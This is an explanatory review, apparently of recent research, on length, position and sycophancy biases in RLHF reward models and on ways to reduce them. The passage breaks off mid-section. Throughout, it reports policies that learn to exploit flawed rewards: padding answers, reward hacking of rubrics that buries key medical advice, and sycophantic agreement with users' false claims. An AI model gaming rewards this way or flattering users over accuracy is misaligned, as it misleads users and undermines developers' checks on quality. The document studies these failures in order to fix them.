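# Length, position and sycophancy biases in reward models, and the methods for reducing them

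## Reward models and three ways they can be biased

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a language model's answer or picks the better of two answers. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, made by people or by other AI systems, and then use its output to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is useful because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. But the answers people prefer also tend to share features other than quality, such as being long or agreeing with the person who asked. A reward model can learn to favor those features, and a language model trained against it will then learn to produce them.

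The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions as late as November 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The later stages of training now also include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Reward models still matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, style and most open-ended questions, and bias is also hardest to notice there.

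### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength $r$ and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

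The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The network that produces the scores is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes the internal state at the end of the answer and returns one number. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

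$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which is about 0.69 when the two scores tie and falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores for different prompts have no common zero point, which complicates correlations computed over many prompts. The loss also has no term for quality, and scoring answers on anything that separates chosen from rejected ones will lower it. If the chosen answer is longer in most pairs, a small bonus for every extra token (the word fragment in which language models read and write) lowers the loss.

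Suppose a reward model has learned a hidden bonus of 0.002 per token. Answer A is 500 tokens longer than answer B, but its quality is 0.5 lower, measured on the same scale as the scores. The bonus adds 500 × 0.002 = 1.0 to A's score relative to B's, so A scores 0.5 higher when it should score 0.5 lower. The model therefore predicts that raters prefer A 62% of the time, compared with 38% without the bonus. The error has a larger effect if a program keeps only the higher-scoring answer, because it will keep A every time.

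*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a roughly similar real example, in which a reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but it lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, so the clause affected the score much more than the error did. This is a single example from a 2024 model, and the extra clause isn't pure padding.

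### From a score to a policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. The usual objective pays the policy for high scores and charges it for drifting away from where it started:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The KL strength β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a smaller β lets training optimise the reward more strongly.

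Two algorithms for training the policy appear often in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, uses a second network to estimate how much better each token did than expected, and makes the better tokens more likely, with a cap on the size of each step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N uses a reward model without further training the policy. It draws N answers from the policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score.

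The objective has an exact solution, from which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build their analysis of what optimisation does to a flawed reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the starting policy multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the odds of A against B change by a factor of $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$.

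The padded answer has an undeserved lead of 0.5. At β = 1, this lead raises its odds against the better answer by a factor of 1.6, which matches the 62-to-38 odds that the Bradley–Terry model assigned. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 150, and at β = 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues use in one of their training runs, it is about 70 billion. A run of a few hundred steps will not get anywhere near that limit, but the limit shows the direction in which training pushes the policy. A reward difference that corresponds to mild disagreement among raters can become near-certainty in the policy, and the exponential amplifies the 0.002 per token just as it amplifies differences in quality.

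The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies, yet they will get the same result on a test that checks only which answer scored higher.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning that it scores each answer on its own. A pairwise judge model is a language model that takes in the prompt and both answers as one text, often writes out some reasoning, and then picks the winner.

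*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys the trade-off. A scalar model returns a single opaque number, and training a language model to produce it can distort what the model learned earlier and make it perform worse on unfamiliar material. Models that write out their judgements give reasons a person can inspect, tend to perform better on new kinds of data, and can improve with extra computation, for example by taking a majority vote over several verdicts. But AI judges have their own biases, including a preference for their own writing and sensitivity to the order in which answers are presented. Lambert adds that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models in tests.

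Judge models are sensitive to order because they see both answers together, and one has to come first. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so it makes no difference which one a program submits first. A widely copied judging prompt from 2023, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to avoid position bias and to ignore the length of the answers. Experimenters do not rely on the instruction alone. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which used judges to test written judging guidelines, gave them four candidate answers in shuffled order. Shuffling keeps position bias from favouring one system over another in the totals, but it does not correct individual verdicts.

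### Length, position and agreement

A reward model has a length bias if an answer's length affects its score even when its quality stays fixed. The bias can favor either longer or shorter answers.

Position bias is a change in the verdict that depends on where an answer or option appears. In judge models, this mostly means whether an answer comes first or second. Scalar models can also have this bias, because a single text can contain a list of options. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of scalar models shift with the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

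Sycophancy bias is a higher score for agreeing with the user, or flattering them, at the expense of accuracy.

A reward model should ignore position entirely, because an answer's position has no bearing on how good it is. Length and agreement both carry some real information, so their influence should not be removed completely. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that raters are typically told to choose the more informative answer. Informative answers take more words. If a user asks for the three main causes of a war, an answer that gives all three will usually be longer than an answer that gives one, and it should score higher. Over a set of such answers, a reward with no correlation to length would no longer favor completeness.

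Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference when correctness stays the same, so that a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one just because it is longer. They distinguish this from "global length neutrality", which is not their target.

The same problem is more serious with agreement. If a user says that seven times eight is 56 and asks whether that's right, the answer should be yes. A reward model that had learned to penalise all agreement would give lower scores to correct answers whenever the user was right. A correction therefore has to account for whether the user is right, as well as whether the answer agrees. Removing useful signal or reversing the bias in this way is called overcorrection.

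### Measuring the biases

The most common measure of length bias is the correlation between reward and length, which has two versions that can give completely different results. The pooled version calculates one correlation across the answers to all prompts, while the within-prompt version calculates a correlation for each prompt's answers and then averages over prompts.

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 3 and 2 to answers of 20 and 40 words to a factual question, and scores of 6 and 5 to essays of 400 and 600 words written for another prompt. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.84, which suggests a strong bias toward length, yet the shorter answer to each prompt scores higher. The pooled correlation mostly reflects the gap in scores between the two prompts. That gap need not mean anything, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change if a constant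 is added to every score for a prompt. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for predicting which answers they will favor.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts rewards for length, using five reward models and the open-ended instructions in the AlpacaEval test set. With responses pooled across prompts, the average correlation between reward and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended up with negative correlations, and three of those correlations were further from zero than before the adjustment.

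Correlations also can't separate the effect of length from the effects of features that tend to accompany it. To isolate one feature, experimenters build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. They then report the preference rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. A rate of 50% means no systematic effect. These pairs are hard to build for length because lengthening an answer often adds content or makes it less clear, as the clause about quantum paradoxes shows.

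The natural test for position bias in judge models is to present each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and measure consistency, which is how often the judge picks the same answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer has a consistency of 0%, and one that picks at random has about 50%. A judge can be consistently wrong, so the test also needs a measure of accuracy.

To measure sycophancy, experimenters add a suggested answer to the user's message, sometimes wrong and sometimes right, and record how often the reward model sides with each kind of suggestion. Fein and colleagues call siding with a wrong suggestion regressive sycophancy and siding with a right one progressive sycophancy. They keep only questions on which the reward model ranks the correct answer first without any suggestion, since deferring to the user is defensible when the model would have been wrong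 anyway. On those questions, the ideal rate is 0% for regressive sycophancy and 100% for progressive sycophancy. Both rates are needed because a reward model that always sided with the user would score 100% on both, and one that always contradicted the user would score 0% on both.

### Three benchmarks

Much of the work on remedies also reports results on general tests of reward models, and three of these recur.

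*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. It tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher on about 3,000 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains. One of these, Ties, uses a different format, in which several answers are equally correct and the model should not strongly favour one correct answer over another. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

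RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot a subtle error when style favours the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues wrote right and wrong answers in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared every combination. In the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6%, worse than guessing. In 2026, Fein and colleagues still found length effects in all five newer reward models they examined, although several now penalised long answers.

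RM-Bench is the only one of the three designed to set style against substance, so a good overall score on either version of RewardBench is little evidence about bias. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that results after PPO can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, regardless of the benchmark score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can establish that a method for reducing bias has worked.

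## The experiments that tied reward to length

By 2023 several teams had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF, but most attributed this to PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. On one of its three datasets, the extra length accounted for nearly all of the gain.

Each dataset had a different source of preferences:

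- WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons, in which people chose between long answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from technical Stack Exchange forums, with the more upvoted answer labelled chosen.
- RLCD holds 40,000 pairs from conversations. A language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse.

The team trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a policy against each reward model, using PPO and Llama-7B, a small open model of the time. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

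### How much of the gain was length

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from changes other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

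The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because WebGPT answers grew so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after training. Tripling the KL strength β gave more overlap, and the share rose to 15%. The Stack figure probably makes the reward model look better than it is, because answers there were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

The team then threw out the reward model and paid the policy for length alone:

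$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset. An answer of exactly the target length earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. To judge the results they used AlpacaFarm, a set of prompted OpenAI models that stand in for human raters. Against the starting policy, the policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

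Longer answers did not always win more often with the AlpacaFarm judges. Drawing eight answers from the starting policy and keeping the longest did much worse than training on length on two of the datasets. On RLCD, this gave 117 tokens and a 52% win rate, while the policy trained on length won 64% with 98 tokens. Removing the KL penalty from that training lengthened the RLCD answers to 163 tokens but lowered the win rate to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that repetitive filler takes a policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty discourages filler and pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding only length also added some content to the answers.

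### How a slight excess becomes a strong preference

The preference data had only a slight imbalance towards long answers, with the longer answer chosen in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the within-prompt correlation between reward and length, over eight answers to each prompt, was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation, so the imbalance can't fully explain the correlation.

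The correlation between reward and length also depends on what else the reward model learns. Suppose it learns nothing from the WebGPT pairs except that the longer answer tends to win. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed 55.7%, which requires a typical lead of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, for the longer answer. This bonus is small, but if nothing else affects the score, it decides every ranking and the correlation with length is close to 1. Correlation measures how much of the variation in scores follows length, so even a small bonus can produce a high correlation in a model that has learned little else.

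The WebGPT reward model picked the answer people preferred in 61.5% of test pairs, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer one. Singhal and colleagues followed pairs through training and found that for most of them, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers stayed near zero. Where the model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when people had rejected that answer. They concluded that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate what the model learns.

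Training the policy then strengthens the preference for longer answers again. At β = 0.04, the value in the standard runs, a reward lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300 in the exact solution to the training objective. The policy can also produce longer answers than those in the data. The WebGPT answers used to train the reward model averaged 169 tokens, and the trained policy's answers averaged 230.

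Answers also grew longer on all three datasets under direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. But preferences don't always favour length. For a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless.

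### The remedies of 2023

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the reward model's training data:

- *Balancing* removed pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one.
- *Mismatched pairs* added examples in which an answer to the right prompt beats an answer to some other prompt.
- *Hard pairs only* kept roughly the half of the data on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

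They also tried four changes to the PPO stage: adding a length penalty to the reward, raising β, rescaling the rewards, and replacing any answer above a length limit. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the share of AlpacaFarm comparisons won against standard PPO. A dash means the run gave no usable result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
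| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balancing | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Hard pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Higher β | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| No long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |

No remedy worked on every dataset. Balancing the data by length on Stack came closest to success, with answers shorter than the starting policy's and a better win rate than standard PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured long answers. Mismatched pairs cut the WebGPT correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly improved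 accuracy, although they did not target length.

The changes to PPO mostly made answers shorter than under standard PPO, but also lowered win rates somewhat. Some of that drop may come from the judges, since AlpacaFarm may itself favour length. Every policy in this group still wrote longer answers than it had before training, and the team found that length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain as under standard PPO. The team concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem.

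### Why one penalty doesn't fit every prompt

The simplest length penalty subtracts a constant times the length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y).$$

Singhal and colleagues used a version of this, adding $(1 - \ell/N)s$ to the reward, where $s$ is the recent standard deviation of rewards and $N$ is roughly the starting policy's average length. The first term, $s$, doesn't affect how two answers compare, so this amounts to a length penalty with $\lambda = s/N$. On RLCD, with $N = 50$, every 50 extra tokens lowered the reward by one standard deviation. On the other two datasets, the reward never rose during training.

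A constant per-token penalty λ cancels the length bias exactly only if the reward model adds the same bonus per token on every prompt. Suppose the bonus is 0.004 per token on a factual question and 0.001 on a question about the three main causes of a war, and the developer sets λ to 0.002. Padding the answer to the factual question still raises its score by 0.002 per token. On the war question, an answer with all three causes is 200 tokens longer than its rival and better by 0.15. The length bonus increases its lead to 0.35, but the penalty subtracts 0.4, so the better answer scores 0.05 below its rival.

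GRPO adds a problem of its own, which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With the penalty included, the training signal for an answer is

$$A = \frac{(r-\bar r) - \lambda(\ell - \bar\ell)}{\mathrm{sd}(r - \lambda\ell)}.$$

If every answer to a hard problem fails, the task rewards are all equal and only the length term differs between answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, leaving $-(\ell-\bar\ell)/\mathrm{sd}(\ell)$, so a small λ pushes training towards the shortest wrong answer as strongly as a large one. In the experiments, answers shrank quickly and task reward fell at every value of λ tested.

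Their alternative multiplies the reward by $1/(1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell)$, where α sets the strength of the penalty. An answer with zero reward can't gain by being short, and the penalty depends on length relative to other answers to the same prompt. They tested it with Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the multiplier, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was 92.8, compared with 90.6 for ordinary GRPO. So training with a newer preference-trained reward model can still make answers much longer, although Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise long answers.

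Other researchers have made the correction more flexible. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small network to learn how reward varies with length, without assuming the relationship is linear. *CoLD* (2025) separates length from quality and recombines them differently for each query, and other designs give the reward model two outputs. Lamparth and colleagues still used the plain penalty in a 2026 training run, where it shortened answers but made the policy overconfident.

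### Longer answers without preference data

Some developers now replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those criteria. Answers still grow longer with this reward, even though it isn't trained on comparisons between answers and so can't inherit a bias from longer answers being chosen more often.

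In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions, and its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They also classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 76.1% of the weight was for including something. It is much easier to list facts that an answer should mention than to list every way it could be bloated or misleading.

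Over training, the policy met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for factual correctness. Using a better model to check the criteria slowed the growth in length but did not stop it. The team acknowledges that its evidence on why answers grew is correlational. Each setup had a single training run.

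*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that medical training on a rubric made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever," one trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case, one of which asks that the referral not be buried in text. On physician criteria kept out of training, the average score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. Giving credit only when a whole group of criteria was met, without changing their wording, raised it to 34.9. When the reward is a simple sum of the criteria, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. These lengthen the answer, but shortening it doesn't correct the missed decision.

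### Length or the content that comes with it

The 2023 results have the same ambiguity. Adding a second good reason to an answer also adds tokens, which can move the answer into a longer bin. The binning method of Singhal and colleagues then attributes its higher reward to length. The 2% on WebGPT is therefore the part of the gain that came with no change in length, and the other 98% combines reward for length itself with reward for the content that the extra words added.

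Asking a model to write more doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a test in which two models gave concise, default and detailed answers to about 400 clinical cases. The instruction changed the content of the answers along with their length, so the slope of score against length reflects both, and the benchmark's length-adjusted scores are only a check on how sensitive the results are.

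Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only its length, then rewrite the result back to its original length category. Rewriting also fixes typos and tidies the prose, so they compared the first rewrite with the second, since both had been tidied. For several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which is hard to guarantee for length because longer rewrites tend to add material and shorter ones to remove it. The reward models were also stronger than those of 2023, so it remains unknown how much the earlier models rewarded length alone.

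## How raters' preference for agreement reaches the reward

When raters choose an answer because it agrees with the user, their choice affects the preference data, just as choosing longer answers does. The effect of agreement is harder to interpret because the answer that agrees with the user is often correct.

### What the preference data rewarded

Much of the evidence against the raters goes back to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. There, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's beliefs, and then predicted the raters' choices from the features alone:

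$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows feature $i$ more strongly than B, −1 if B shows it more strongly, and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is a Bradley–Terry model with 23 named features instead of a neural network. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

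Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features of raters' choices, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, close to the 0.23 that length alone would give on WebGPT.

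Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for persuasive answers that endorsed each one with its scores for answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

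The 95% figure probably overstates the bias, because the endorsements also had more content than the bare corrections, which gave no details. The team had also drawn 4,096 endorsements for each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, but did not select the corrections this way. This selection affects the 45% figure too. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers were not the users who held the false belief, so their mistakes can't come from wanting an agreeable answer to their own question.

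Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, selected answers that agreed less often with users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their writing followed their stated opinion more closely. The policy was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training had also contributed. When the team added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring it, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. This suggests that it could often distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones but gave the difference too little weight.

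Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked how often raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The figures below give the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

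| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues drew their pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, but Chatbot Arena voters also strongly preferred agreement with false moral claims.

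These results weaken the idea that raters simply like flattery, though they don't contradict the 2023 analysis, which held other features constant. They also suggest that sycophancy can arise without any rater making a mistake. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

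### From a reward gap to a more agreeable policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and set $A=1$ for an answer that endorses it and $A=0$ for one that doesn't. They write β for optimisation pressure, the inverse of the KL strength. With β as the KL strength, their first theorem reads

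$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The left side is the change in the share of agreeing answers. The theorem follows from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The new share is therefore $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, and subtracting the old share leaves the covariance divided by $Z$. So agreement grows exactly when the starting policy's agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other answers.

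If a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree, the change is also equal to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with a false claim, every agreeing answer scores 1.2, every correction scores 0.7, and β is 0.5. Then $m_1 = e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$ and $m_0 = e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$, so $Z = 0.3 \times 11.0 + 0.7 \times 4.1 \approx 6.1$. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 7.0 / 6.1, or about 0.24, from 30% to 54%. At β = 0.1, the same scores raise it to 98%.

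The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting policy almost never agrees with the false claim. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a policy confident in its own knowledge is at little risk from amplification holds only for mild optimisation. With the same scores and a starting rate of 1%, agreement rises to 2.7% at β = 0.5 but to 60% at β = 0.1.

When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is roughly $1 + r/\beta$, and the change becomes approximately

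$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. This gives the mean-gap condition: under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. In the example, the approximation predicts a rise of 21 points, against the true 24.

Under stronger optimisation, a few extreme scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5, so that corrections average 0.05. Starting from 30%, agreement rises slightly to 32% at β = 1, but falls to about 1% under the stronger optimisation at β = 0.5, because the policy shifts towards the few corrections that score 5. A few very high-scoring agreeing answers would instead increase agreement.

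Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that an answer's rank replaces its exponentiated reward. The change in agreement is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The size of a reward gap therefore matters only through its effect on rank. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even by 0.01, best-of-4 returns agreement whenever at least one of the four answers agrees. If 30% of the starting policy's answers agree, that happens 76% of the time.

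### From raters' choices to a reward gap

To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$. Only these pairs compare agreement with correction directly. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then average over pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

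If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity learns a mean gap equal to this number. Raters therefore need only a mild preference to produce the gap of 0.5 in the first example, choosing the agreeing answer in 62% of mixed pairs.

A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when raters choose it more often than not, because the average reward gap depends on log-odds, which have no lower limit. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The rest are absurd, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

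However, agreement can rise even when the mean gap is negative. With the scores from this example and the same 30% starting agreement, the exact formula gives a 46% share of agreeing answers at β = 0.5, because training stops the policy from giving the absurd answers and makes the plausible ones more common. Agreement falls only when β is above roughly 10, which is far weaker optimisation than in the training runs described earlier, where β was 0.02 and 0.04. At realistic values of β, the exponential averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ are therefore a better guide than the mean gap to whether agreement will rise.

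Real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the theory also needs a margin for error. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by ε on average. The mean gap is then positive whenever $B(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55% of the time.

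Collecting more labels won't remove a preference that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point about the effects of stress on raters, but so far only as a hypothesis. Changing who does the rating might help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people with a false belief tend to favour answers that agree with it. The large gap for false moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since users there vote on answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

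### Measured gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a gap. In their prompts, the user either adds a wrong guess to a factual question or challenges a previous answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

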